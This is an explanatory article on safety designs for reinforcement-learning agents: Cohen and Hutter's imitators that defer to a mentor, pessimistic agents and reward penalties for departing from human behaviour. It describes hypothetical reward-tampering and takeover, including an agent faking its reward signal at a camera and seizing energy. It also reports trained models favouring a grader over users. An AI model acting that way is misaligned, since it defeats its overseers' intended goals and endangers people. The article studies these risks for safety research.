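# Safety designs that make AI agents imitate humans or act pessimistically under uncertainty

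## Why a reward-maximising agent is thought to need limits

In reinforcement learning, a piece of software called an agent learns from experience which actions raise a number called the reward, which its designers set up to rise when things go as they wish. The method has produced programs that beat people at chess and Go, and developers also use it to train the leading language models. Michael K. Cohen, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcus Hutter, of Google DeepMind and the Australian National University, argue that a far more capable agent of this kind would be dangerous even if nobody gave it a wrong reward. With various co-authors, they have designed agents that choose their actions under tighter limits. Some copy a human, some assume the worst about unfamiliar situations, and some seek reward only while behaving much as a human would.

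### The agent and its beliefs

In the formal work, the agent takes an action at each time step, and its environment returns an observation and a reward, usually a number between 0 and 1. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action, given everything the agent has seen and done so far. Because the rule depends on the whole history, one fixed policy can describe an agent that experiments for its first hundred steps and then stops.

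The theory counts near rewards for more than distant ones. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the value of a policy is the expected size of

(1 − γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

where r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after it, and so on. The factor in front keeps the value between 0 and 1, so a steady reward of 0.5 has value 0.5. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps later counts about 35% as much as an immediate one.

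The agent does not know how its environment works, so it starts with a collection of *world-models*, each a hypothesis about which observations and rewards follow from which actions, and gives each one a starting weight. After every step, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability of what just happened under that model, then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. This is Bayes' rule, and the new weight, called the *posterior weight*, is the probability the agent now gives to that model. Suppose models A and B start at 0.5 each. Under model A, pressing a lever brings a reward nine times in ten, and under model B three times in ten. If the agent presses the lever and gets the reward, the weights become 0.45 and 0.15, which rescale to 0.75 and 0.25. A second reward raises A's weight to 0.9. A standard Bayesian agent averages the value of each policy over the models, using these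 weights, and follows the policy with the highest average.

None of this helps much if the true hypothesis is missing from the collection. Most of the theorems therefore assume *realizability*, which means that the agent's hypotheses include the true environment and the true policy of any human it learns from. One way to make this a weak assumption is to include every computable environment. A *universal prior* is a starting belief over all of them that favours those with short programs. Each extra bit of program length roughly halves an environment's starting probability, so ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less probable. *AIXI*, an ideal agent that Hutter devised, maximises expected reward under this prior. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that, under some assumptions, AIXI does reasonably well in every computable environment.

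No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute its beliefs exactly. Theorists study it anyway. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, point out that making an agent cautious is hard even with unlimited computing power, so it makes sense to solve the ideal case first and look for approximations later. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, add that AIXI is a suitable model of advanced AI because it idealises a known bias of large neural networks towards simple hypotheses. This second reason is weaker, because a network can share that bias without sharing AIXI's goal.

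### Seizing the reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an agent that learns its goal from rewards can never tell whether that goal is the reward itself or what the reward represents. The designers send a high reward to signal that something about the world is satisfactory. The agent may conclude that they were satisfied by the sending of the reward, and no observation can refute that.

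The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* presents the argument to general readers using the example of a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. The agent sees the number through a camera and picks actions to maximise it. Two world-models fit its experience equally well. In one, reward equals the number on the box, and in the other, it equals the number that reaches the camera. While the two numbers agree, Bayes' rule leaves the models' relative weights unchanged. A rational agent has a reason to test which model is right, for example by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the lens. The camera registers a 1 and the agent records a reward of 1, which rules out the box model. The test always has this result because any reward the agent records has arrived through the camera.

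From then on, the agent works to keep a 1 in the camera's view forever. More energy can always reduce the risk that an asteroid or a person interfering with the camera damages it, so the agent competes with people for all the usable energy on Earth.

Six assumptions carry the argument from the camera to the catastrophe. Cohen restates and defends them in a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* ("X-risk" is short for existential risk). In plain words they are:

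1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including where reward comes from, at least as well as a human does.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on them.
3. It has no large initial bias against the hypothesis that its goal is the physical reward signal.
4. An experiment that separates this hypothesis from the intended one is possible and cheap.
5. If no conceivable theoretical argument rules an achievement out, an agent with a rich enough range of actions can probably manage it.
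6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one at any game that it is possible to win.

Cohen holds some of the six assumptions more firmly than others. An agent that has only seen chessboards would probably have a strong bias towards the model in which reward comes from winning at chess. An agent that cares only about the near future might not find the experiment worthwhile. For very advanced agents whose developers take no care to avoid the argument, Cohen gives a 40% chance that at least 40% would fail to weigh learning rationally, and a 5% chance that at least 90% would. These odds are one person's judgements and are deliberately generous to optimists. The paper's conclusion is about what is likely if all six assumptions hold.

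The main objection comes from *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), in which the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that deep reinforcement learning will not produce agents that primarily value their reward signal. Reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it. A robot rewarded for picking up trash learns routines for recognising trash, seeking it and putting it away, but it need not come to care about the signal. Training can still instil an unintended goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin, which always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and learned to run to the right.

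Cohen replies with a thought experiment in which an agent faces one unfamiliar video game after another and plays each fifty times. To do well, it must test ideas about where reward comes from and then go after the source. An agent that has found this strategy effective would at least consider it elsewhere. This is a fairly convincing argument that a very capable agent will model the origin of its reward. It is a weaker argument that the agent will pursue reward by any route, since a human player can study exactly how a game awards points and still refuse to cheat. AIXI pursues reward by definition, so the open question is how closely trained systems resemble it.

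There is now some evidence that training can produce reward-seeking, though the behaviour observed falls far short of taking control of a grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI fine-tuned models on invented documents about the differing preferences of two authorities, such as the grader that scores a model's work and the model's users. They then checked whether the models' behaviour followed what the documents said about the grader. Intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training, often followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers. Models that the researchers explicitly trained to exploit flaws in their rewards became much more sensitive to beliefs about the grader.

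### Exploring until something breaks

Even an agent with perfectly chosen rewards would have to explore, and exploration can be fatal. Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids this problem by assuming *ergodicity*, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) dropped that assumption and asked what happens to an agent that is guaranteed to eventually act optimally.

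The guarantee they examined, *strong asymptotic optimality*, requires that in any computable environment, the gap between the value of the agent's policy and the best value achievable from its current position shrinks to zero with probability 1. This standard is lenient. An agent stuck in a trap where every reward is 0 meets it, because no policy could do better from there.

The theorem also assumes "No Heaven", the condition that no course of action in the true environment has a value that approaches 1, which would mean near-maximal rewards for ever. Under these conditions, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to the agent. An event is inaccessible when the agent no longer has endlessly recurring, recognisable occasions to cause it with some fixed minimum probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed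 or unable to destroy itself.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent tries some action, say jumping off a cliff, only five times, although it keeps getting the chance. A second environment is identical to the real one until the sixth jump, after which every reward is maximal forever. This environment is computable, so the guarantee covers it too. Because the agent never jumps a sixth time, it can't tell the two environments apart and behaves the same in both. In the second, it repeatedly passes up a value of 1 while its own value stays below 1, which breaks the guarantee. The same reasoning works for any finite number of jumps, so the agent must jump infinitely often. If each jump destroys it with probability at least ε, its chance of surviving n jumps is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. With ε at 1%, that chance is below 1% after 500 jumps. Cohen and colleagues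 prove a similar result for agents that need only be optimal on average over time.

"Incapacitated" is the paper's interpretation of the second outcome, based on the argument that an advanced agent in the real world must have lost much of its power to act if it cannot reach any state of destruction. That seems right for most agents, although the theorem does not specify how the danger became unreachable.

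The result does not apply to AIXI, which has no such guarantee. AIXI explores only when its beliefs make exploring worthwhile, and Cohen and colleagues give a small example of a Bayesian agent that stops. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other either never gives a reward, which the agent assigns a prior weight of 0.5, or gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. With γ at 0.9, trying the uncertain action at the first step has an expected value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent should explore. If it tries at step 100 and gets nothing, the posterior weight of "never gives a reward" rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent should give up. It may therefore give up too early and miss something good. AIXI is not safe either, since Ebtekar and Cohen note that its prior determines whether it avoids traps or is drawn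 into them.

### Mentors and the three designs

An agent that knows nothing about its environment cannot learn which experiments it would survive without running some of them. The designs therefore get this knowledge from a *mentor*, a trusted human or known-safe policy that the agent learns from and can hand control to. *Deferring* means letting the mentor choose the action. Cohen, Catt and Hutter ended their paper with an agent, Mentee, that leaves all its exploring to a mentor.

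Having the mentor act, rather than veto the agent's plans, is especially useful in complicated settings. A surgeon may never happen to carry out a long and disastrous sequence of steps, simply because it is long and strange, yet may fail to recognise the danger if a machine proposed it. The mentor also helps with the first problem. An agent that only enters situations its mentor would enter has little chance to act on a mistaken goal in other situations, and the mentor would presumably avoid seizing the reward channel.

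The first design is an *imitator*, a system trained to choose actions with the probabilities a human would, which asks the human when it is unsure. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) shows that events that would be unlikely with the human in charge stay unlikely with the imitator in charge. The second design uses *pessimism*. The agent chooses actions by a worst-case or deliberately lowered estimate of what uncertain options will bring, so that it avoids *unprecedented events*, kinds of event that can be described but have not yet occurred in its history. The third design maximises reward but penalises the agent for departing from a human-like *base policy*. The departure is usually measured by KL divergence, which quantifies how far one probability distribution is from another. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues,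 2025) shows that the usual form of this method can fail and investigates how to improve it.

Some well-known writers on AI risk doubt that even the imitator is safe. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reply to arguments from Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, David Krueger, Gwern Branwen, and Evan Hubinger and colleagues. The designers themselves have other doubts. Cohen expects that keeping an agent close to human behaviour will become "dramatically less useful" once reinforcement learning is generally superhuman, and Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that they had to give up tractability to get their pessimistic agent's guarantee.

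The disagreements are about whether imitators are safe at all, how much human help the designs need, how far the agents can exceed human performance, and whether a version that a computer can run keeps the guarantees.

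## Imitating a human and asking when unsure

### The simple argument

An imitator is trained to behave as a human would and has no reward to seize. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that this target is safe. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they had it. A system that took control and then let everyone die would be an extremely poor imitation of a human on both counts, and easy to tell apart from one. A sufficiently advanced imitator will probably imitate well, so it will probably not do this.

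The claim is only about a system that gains enough power to leave everyone defenceless and then causes or allows extinction, so an imitator of a fraudster might still commit fraud. Cohen and Hutter argue that because powerful optimisation is pushing the system towards being indistinguishable from a human, anyone who predicts a catastrophe should have to justify every step of the story. A later section examines six such stories and their replies.

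The historical premise is the weaker of the two. Nobody has ever been able to take total control easily, so we can't learn from history what people would do if they could. The premise about extinction is stronger, because few people would want everyone else dead however much power they had.

The argument also assumes that an advanced imitator imitates well in every situation it reaches. Ordinary training doesn't ensure that, because it tests the imitator only in situations the human reached.

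### How small errors compound

Developers usually build an imitator by *behaviour cloning*, which means recording what the mentor does in each situation and training a model to predict it. A careful driver, for example, produces hardly any recordings of a car drifting off the road, so an imitator that steers slightly wrong enters a situation its training barely covered, where it is more likely to make another mistake.

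*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives a bound on how many mistakes an imitator can be expected to make. Suppose the imitator errs with probability ε at each step, as measured in situations the mentor reaches, and the task lasts T steps. If errors stayed isolated, the expected number of mistakes would be Tε. But one error may lead to a situation so unfamiliar that the imitator gets every later step wrong too. The first error can happen at any of the T steps, with probability at most ε at each, and can result in up to T mistakes in total, so the expected number is at most T²ε. With ε at 0.1% and 100 steps, that is up to 10 expected mistakes instead of 0.1.

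Some tasks do behave this way. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example in which a model predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. If the items are 0s and 1s, a wrong prediction can make every later one wrong until a second error cancels the first. With the same ε and T, the formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes.

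In their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), the imitator acts and the mentor then says what they would have done in each situation it reached. Developers add the answers to the training data, retrain the imitator and repeat the process. The number of mistakes then grows only in proportion to T, as long as the mentor could recover from the imitator's errors. But the imitator has to get into bad situations to learn how to get out of them. That did no harm in the video games Ross and colleagues used, *Super Tux Kart* and *Super Mario Bros.*, but it's a poor way to learn about irreversible mistakes.

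*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) later showed that quadratic growth is not inherent in behaviour cloning. The paper analysed training with the *logarithmic loss*, which penalises a model by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the mentor's action. The penalties for an episode add up to minus the logarithm of the probability of the mentor's entire sequence of actions, so training fits whole episodes rather than isolated steps. The number of demonstrations needed does not depend on the episode's length if the mentor's policy is among the candidates, the candidates share what they learn across steps, and the total reward for an episode has a fixed limit. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game *BeamRider*, the imitator performed no worse when episodes were longer.

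This good news depends on realizability, the assumption that some candidate matches the mentor exactly. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning*, show what can go wrong without it. In their example, a model with one adjustable number has to handle a common situation and a rare one. Each episode has H steps, and the rare situation comes up in one episode out of H. When it does, all H steps add to the penalty, which makes up for its rarity. Training therefore sets the number to suit the rare situation, which spoils the model's behaviour in the common one. The resulting error is about H times that of the best available setting, and more data doesn't help.

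*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) suggested that an efficient method was unlikely to do much better than this factor of H in the worst case. For a simple class of models, Jiang and colleagues found an efficient method that reduces the factor to about √H. They also proved that, if NP-hard problems have no efficient randomised solution, no efficient method that must pick a model from the class can do better in general. Experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) likewise suggest that a mismatch between mentor and candidates is a more basic cause of compounding than a shortage of data.

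Robots face a harder version of the problem, because they choose from a continuous range of movements rather than a list of actions. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a stable system, where disturbances die away by themselves. The result applies to any method that learns only from recordings and produces a smooth, deterministic imitator. Predicting several movements at a time can reduce this compounding of errors. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) finds the same reduction when the imitator decides at every step but predicts from past states.

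Human mentors also make slips. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, studied an imitator that tries to perform as well as the mentor would without slips. If slips affect 10% of steps, only about one 100-step demonstration in 38,000 is free of them. An imitator that learns only from recordings needs a number of demonstrations that grows exponentially with the length of the task. If it can ask the mentor about the situations it reaches, the number grows only polynomially. This is a reason to keep the mentor available, though it matters more for an imitator's usefulness than for its safety, because copying the mentor with slips included can be enough for a safety design.

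Even a very accurate imitator may not be safe in the sense that Cohen and Hutter need. Suppose the imitator's probability for any event is always within one percentage point of the mentor's. An event with a one-in-a-billion chance under the mentor could then have a chance of about 1% under the imitator. Cohen and colleagues argue in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* that this can be far worse than a rise from 1% to 2%, because people may have a very good reason to keep the event so rare. It looks no worse if there is a fixed limit on how bad any outcome can count as being.

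They also point out that earlier formal work assumed that the environment restarts, as if a driving agent got a new car after every crash. A sales representative who offends a client can't begin the relationship again. Their imitator is for settings like this, where it must learn while acting in one continuous history.

### How the imitator chooses an action

The imitator of Cohen and colleagues starts with a weighted list of *mentor models*, each a policy that the mentor might be following. The list may be infinite, as long as one can number its members. The imitator needs no world-model, since it only has to predict the mentor's choices and not what they will lead to. At every time step, it does the following:

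1. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule, using only the steps at which the mentor chose the action. Its own actions tell it nothing about the mentor, so they leave the weights unchanged.
2. It ranks the models by posterior weight and keeps a *top set*. A model belongs to the top set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. The designers choose α, a number between 0 and 1.
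3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives to that action, and takes the action with that probability.
4. These lowest probabilities usually sum to less than 1. With the probability left over, it defers and the mentor chooses.

Suppose there are only three models and two actions, A and B:

| Mentor model | Weight | Probability of A | Probability of B |
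|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

With α at 0.05, all three models are in the top set, because even the third, which has the least support, has a 0.1 share of the combined weight. The lowest probability for A is 0.6 and the lowest for B is 0.1. The imitator therefore picks A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.1, and defers with the remaining 0.3.

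Suppose the imitator defers and the mentor picks B. The third model gave B a low probability, so its weight falls to about 0.03, while the first model now has about 0.58 and the second about 0.39. The third model drops out of the top set, leaving only the first two. If the same choice comes up again, the imitator picks A with probability 0.6, picks B with probability 0.3, and defers with probability 0.1. It defers less often than before because the two remaining models give similar probabilities.

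The imitator asks for help when the models in its top set disagree. If they all predict the same behaviour, it acts alone, even in an entirely new situation. If even one of them gives an action a probability of 0, the imitator never takes that action on its own initiative. Cohen and colleagues took this approach from the pessimistic agent that Cohen and Hutter designed in 2020.

### What the theorems guarantee

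In the example, the imitator discarded the third model after a single observation. If the third model was the true one, its caution now protects against the wrong possibilities. Theorem 2 limits the chance of this. Let w be the starting weight of the mentor's true policy. With probability at least

1 − α/w

the true policy stays in the top set at every step, forever. In the example, if the third model is true, w is 0.1. An α of 0.05 then guarantees only a 50% chance of never losing the truth, while an α of 0.001 guarantees 99%. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below w. The designers don't know w, because they don't know the mentor's true policy, and a later section returns to this difficulty.

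The proof tracks z, which is 1 divided by the true policy's current weight. If the third model is true, z starts at 10. The mentor picks A with probability 0.9, which lowers z to about 7.7, or B with probability 0.1, which raises it to 31, so the average is still exactly 10. In general, z never rises on average. It behaves like the money of a gambler who plays fair or unfavourable games and can't go into debt. Starting with £10, such a gambler has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching £1,000. So the true policy's weight has at most a 1% chance of ever falling from 0.1 to 0.001, and while its weight is above 0.001, the true policy is certain to be in the top set.

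The other safety theorems apply while the true policy is in the top set. The imitator uses the lowest probability that any top model gives an action, so it can't take an action by itself more often than the mentor would. It can also defer to the mentor, who may then take the same action. If the chance of deferring is θ, the total probability of any action is at most 1 + θ times the mentor's probability of taking it. Suppose the first model in the example is true and the imitator hasn't yet seen the mentor act. The imitator takes A by itself with probability 0.6 and defers with probability 0.3, and the mentor takes A with probability 0.7. The total probability of A is then 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.81, which is below the limit of 1.3 × 0.7 = 0.91.

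These factors multiply over time, so ten steps with θ at 0.3 could make a particular sequence of events nearly 14 times as likely as under the mentor. Another theorem shows that the imitator defers less and less often, which brings the factor for a single step closer to 1.

Theorem 4 uses this to bound how far the imitator's whole history can depart from the mentor's. It assumes that α is less than w and that the setting is *fair*, meaning that neither the environment nor the mentor reacts differently depending on who chose an action. Define

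s = (number of actions) × (24/w + 12) / α³

Given that the true policy stays in the top set, the KL divergence between the two distributions over the first t steps, with the imitator's first, is at most

s^(1/3) × t^(2/3) / (1 − α/w)² − log(1 − α/w)

The important part is t^(2/3), which grows only a hundredfold when t grows a thousandfold, so the average divergence per step shrinks towards zero. The order of the two distributions also matters. KL divergence in this direction is large when the imitator often causes something that the mentor would almost never cause. It is much smaller when the imitator leaves out some of what the mentor does, which is the safer kind of error.

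Theorem 5, which Cohen and colleagues call "Preserving Unlikeliness", is about individual bad events. Take any event that can happen within the first t steps, and let p be its probability with the mentor in charge throughout. In a fair setting, the probability that it happens with the imitator in charge, while the true policy stays in the top set, is at most

t²s / [log(t²s / 27p) − 3 log log(1 + t^(2/3) s^(1/3) / 3p^(1/3))]³

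This bound goes to zero as p does. If p is exactly zero, the imitator can't cause the event at all while the true policy is in the top set. Nobody has to list the dangerous events in advance or say how bad each one is. The theorem formalizes the simple argument for imitation by showing that if the mentor would almost certainly never take over the world, the probability that the imitator does is limited.

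However, this bound is very weak because it shrinks only *polylogarithmically*, roughly in inverse proportion to the cube of the logarithm of 1/p. Once p is small enough, doubling the number of zeros after its decimal point makes the bound only about eight times smaller. In the three-model example, with w at 0.1 and α at 0.001, s is about 5 × 10¹¹. Over 1,000 steps, the bound is then below 1, and therefore informative, only if p is less than about 10 to the power of −345,000. The fact that no human has ever taken total control isn't enough to show that p is anywhere near that small.

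The constants in Theorem 4 have the same problem. In this example, the imitator's design already keeps the divergence below 1 nat per step, and the theorem gives a tighter bound only after more than 500 billion steps.

One reason for the slow rate is that the theorem about deferring holds only on average. A very unlikely event may involve a history in which the imitator goes on deferring for much longer than usual, so the factors of 1 + θ accumulate. Rarer events can involve more unusual histories, and the proof has to cover them all. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether the dependence on α can be improved, but they suggest that stronger results may exist. Neither theorem gives a guarantee if the true policy drops out of the top set, which has an α/w chance of happening.

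The theorems are more convincing as evidence that such an imitator is possible. Cohen (2023), in *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation*, writes that, to his knowledge, nobody had previously shown that an imitator exists for environments that never reset. Theorem 2 is also useful at ordinary values of α. Reducing α by a factor of ten reduces the limit on the chance of dropping the true model by the same factor, but the imitator then keeps more models under consideration and defers for longer.

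### The travel agency experiment

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator in a small simulation. The mentor works for a high-end travel agency and arranges restaurants for three fussy clients. At each step, the first client needs a recommendation with probability 1/4 and each of the others with probability 1/16. Otherwise, there is nothing to do. The mentor answers four yes-or-no questions about the restaurant: whether it should have many vegetarian options, whether it should have a Michelin star, whether it should serve unfamiliar local specialities, and whether it should look good on Instagram.

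The clients want variety, so the mentor's answers are random. For each client and question, the mentor says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. A complete policy has twelve such probabilities, so there are 3¹², or 531,441, mentor models. The true one is among them.

Clients leave for good once they become convinced that the recommendations don't follow the right probabilities. In the simulation, this happens when some other set of probabilities explains the recommendations more than 100 times better than the right one. A client who always wants a certain feature, such as a Michelin star, leaves after one restaurant without it. The mentor hardly ever loses a client.

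The researchers set α at 10⁻¹⁴ and ran the simulation 20 times with different random seeds, for 32,768 steps each. No client left in any run. The imitator deferred an average of about 487 times per run (with a spread of about 53), or on about 1.5% of all steps and about 4% of those on which a client needed a recommendation.

In one run, after 1,000 steps, the best-supported model assigned a probability of 2/9 to the answers "no, yes, no, yes" for the second client. Another model in the top set assigned them 1/9. The imitator used the lower figure, although by then it had strong evidence for the higher one. Because α is so small, a model has to become extremely improbable before the imitator excludes it from the top set.

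If all the models start with equal weight, the chance of ever losing the true one is at most about one in 190 million, by Theorem 2. The other two theorems can't explain the good result, because s is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ here, which makes their bounds too loose to be useful over 32,768 steps. Without an ordinary imitator for comparison, it is hard to judge how much the imitator's caution helped. The task was also easier in one important way, because the mentor's exact policy was on the list, which will rarely be true when the mentor is a real person.

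## Assuming the worst about new situations

An agent that imitates a person has no reason to outperform that person, but one that pursues reward might. This is why Cohen and Hutter also worked on a reward-seeking agent that is pessimistic about anything new. In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen said that ideally nobody would use this approach and everyone would stick with imitation. He proposes it for developers who want better-than-human performance.

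### Disasters nobody listed

Cohen and Hutter consider it infeasible to define every bad outcome that an agent should avoid in a sufficiently complex environment, where it can fail in ways that nobody has thought of. An agent that expects the worst from anything new doesn't need a list of bad outcomes, because it avoids unforeseen disasters on the grounds that they are new.

In a very simple environment, an agent could stay safe by taking only actions that the mentor has already taken in exactly the same state. But a complex environment hardly ever returns to exactly the same state, and an action that was safe last time may no longer be safe. The agent therefore needs to judge which new situations are similar enough to old ones. In Cohen and Hutter's design, it does this using its own world-models.

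Researchers had studied planning for the worst case before 2020. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments from 2003 in which Gaskett found that extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Other researchers limited the worst case to a margin of error around a known model of the environment. However, an agent can know the environment that well everywhere only if it has already seen the failures it is supposed to avoid.

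In the *Alignment Newsletter*, Rohin Shah called the point underlying Cohen and Hutter's design underrated. Shah wrote that, in some sense, avoiding an existential catastrophe only requires that AI systems don't do "crazy high-impact things in new situations". But Shah doubted that the approach could be both safe enough and useful enough.

### The pessimistic agent

The 2020 agent keeps two lists of weighted hypotheses. One contains world-models and the other contains mentor-models like the imitator's. The designers choose a number β between 0 and 1, which sets how pessimistic the agent is. At every time step, the agent does the following:

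1. It updates the weights on both lists by Bayes' rule.
2. It ranks the world-models by posterior weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds β. These are its top models.
3. For each policy, it finds the lowest value that the policy has in any of the top models. This is the policy's *pessimistic value*.
4. It picks the policy with the highest pessimistic value, and then either follows it or defers to the mentor.

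Suppose the agent has three world-models and is choosing between a familiar plan and a new one:

| World-model | Weight | Value of the familiar plan | Value of the new plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Second | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Third | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0 |

A standard Bayesian agent averages over the models, gets 0.825 for the new plan and 0.495 for the familiar one, and picks the new plan. With β at 0.9, the pessimistic agent also picks the new plan. The first two models already have a combined weight of 0.95, so the agent ignores the third, and the new plan's worst case is 0.7, compared with 0.5 for the familiar plan. With β at 0.99, the agent includes the third model. The new plan's worst case drops to 0, and the agent prefers the familiar plan, whose worst case is 0.4. Once a model is included, its exact weight stops mattering, so a model with a weight of 5% has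 as much influence as one that is almost certain. Models outside the top group have no influence, which is why Cohen describes the agent in the interview as assuming the worst case "within reason".

On its own, this agent might never find out that the new plan works, so it sometimes defers to the mentor, who can show it. To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, with probabilities equal to their weights, and calculates the value that mentor would achieve in that world. It then adds a random positive amount to its own pessimistic value, for example a number drawn uniformly from between 0 and 2, and defers if the mentor's value is still higher. Suppose β is 0.99 and the agent draws the first world-model and a mentor who would follow the new plan. The mentor's value is 0.9 and the agent's is 0.4, so the agent defers if the random amount is below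 0.5, which happens one time in four.

The agent also defers whenever its best pessimistic value is 0, which means that for every policy, some top model predicts no further reward. Cohen and Hutter call this the *zero condition*. They assume that the real rewards never fall below some small positive number, which ensures that the condition occurs only finitely often. Cohen notes that if the designers violated this assumption, the performance results would fail but the safety results would still hold.

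If the mentor carries out the new plan and earns a reward, the third model is wrong and its weight goes to 0. The new plan's worst case is then 0.7, and the agent is willing to follow the plan by itself. In general, Cohen and Hutter prove that the top models' predictions about the agent's actual behaviour all converge to the truth. Their predictions may still differ for things the agent has never tried, so the agent remains pessimistic about those.

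### Why the agent respects precedent

The main safety result, Theorem 11, is about events. An event E is any set of possible histories that end with an action, and it happens when the agent's history, including its latest action, belongs to that set. Cohen's example is "Everyone is probably about to be dead." The designers only need an upper limit on how much computation it would take to recognise this event, not a formal definition of it.

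Cohen and Hutter proved that if β is close enough to 1, then over its whole lifetime the agent will probably never make E happen unless the mentor has done so first. They named this the Probably Respecting Precedent Theorem, and in his thesis Cohen describes the result as "without precedent in the literature".

The proof uses a copy of the true environment that behaves identically until E happens, then gives a reward of 0 forever. To ensure that the agent's list of world-models includes this copy, Cohen and Hutter let the list include every model that a program can compute within certain limits on time and memory, such as polynomial time. The check for E must be quick enough to run at every step within the same limits. If it is, a program can simulate the true environment, run the check after each action, and switch to zero reward once the check detects E.

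As long as E hasn't happened, the true environment and its doomed copy assign the same probability to everything the agent sees. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies both weights by the same number at every step, so the ratio of the copy's weight to the true environment's weight stays at a constant, c_E. However much experience the agent gathers without E happening, it gets no evidence against the idea that E would be a disaster.

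The true model's weight is unlikely to fall very far, by the same gambler's argument that applies to the imitator. So the doomed copy's weight will probably stay above some minimum too. If that minimum is more than 1 − β, the other models' combined weight is less than β, so the copy must be among the top models.

Suppose the agent considers a policy whose next action would cause E. This policy earns nothing in the doomed copy, so its pessimistic value is 0. If another policy has a positive pessimistic value, the agent prefers that one. Otherwise, the zero condition holds and the mentor chooses the action. The agent itself does not cause E in either case.

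With w for the true environment's starting weight, the probability that the agent respects the precedent is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c_E × w)

Suppose the check for E adds 20 bits to the program for the true environment. Each bit halves the weight, so c_E is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. If w is 0.1 and the designers accept a 1% chance of failure, 1 − β can be at most 0.01 × 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰, or about 10⁻⁹. The agent must therefore consider the worst case over all but about a billionth of its belief.

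A starting weight of 0.1 seems high for a model of the whole world. Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor can choose all the actions for an initial period, and the designers can then treat the agent's beliefs as the starting point. By then, the true model could have a large weight. The doomed copy's share doesn't change during this training as long as the mentor doesn't cause E.

The proof also gives slightly more than the theorem states. The guarantee can fail only if the truth's weight falls too far, and whether that happens doesn't depend on E. The 1% allowance in the example therefore covers every event with a c_E of at least 2⁻²⁰ at once. If each event needed its own allowance, many small risks could add up to a large one, and the designers would have to consider how many possible disasters there were.

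One corollary is that if a fast enough program can tell which actions the mentor would never take, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never take them either. This condition is easy to meet when the mentor is a simple program but hard when the mentor is a person. Another corollary is that, with high probability, causing an unprecedented event is never useful to the agent as a means to something else, because the doomed copy gives no reward after the event.

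### When the mentor takes the last step

Theorem 11 covers only the action that immediately causes E, not what happens before it. An example from Cohen and Hutter shows the difficulty, although they use it to make another point. The mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns a reward of 1, and tails, which earns 1/2. They prove that however pessimistic the agent is, it will choose heads more than half the time in the long run. An observer who suspects a slight bias towards heads will therefore eventually become 99% certain of it, which would be unlikely if the mentor had made every choice.

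The observer becoming 99% certain is also an event, and a program can recognise it by counting. By Theorem 11, a pessimistic enough agent will probably not take the action that causes it for the first time. But the event is certain to happen, so the mentor must usually cause it. The agent produces many heads, which bring the count just short of the threshold, and then an honest flip by the mentor crosses it.

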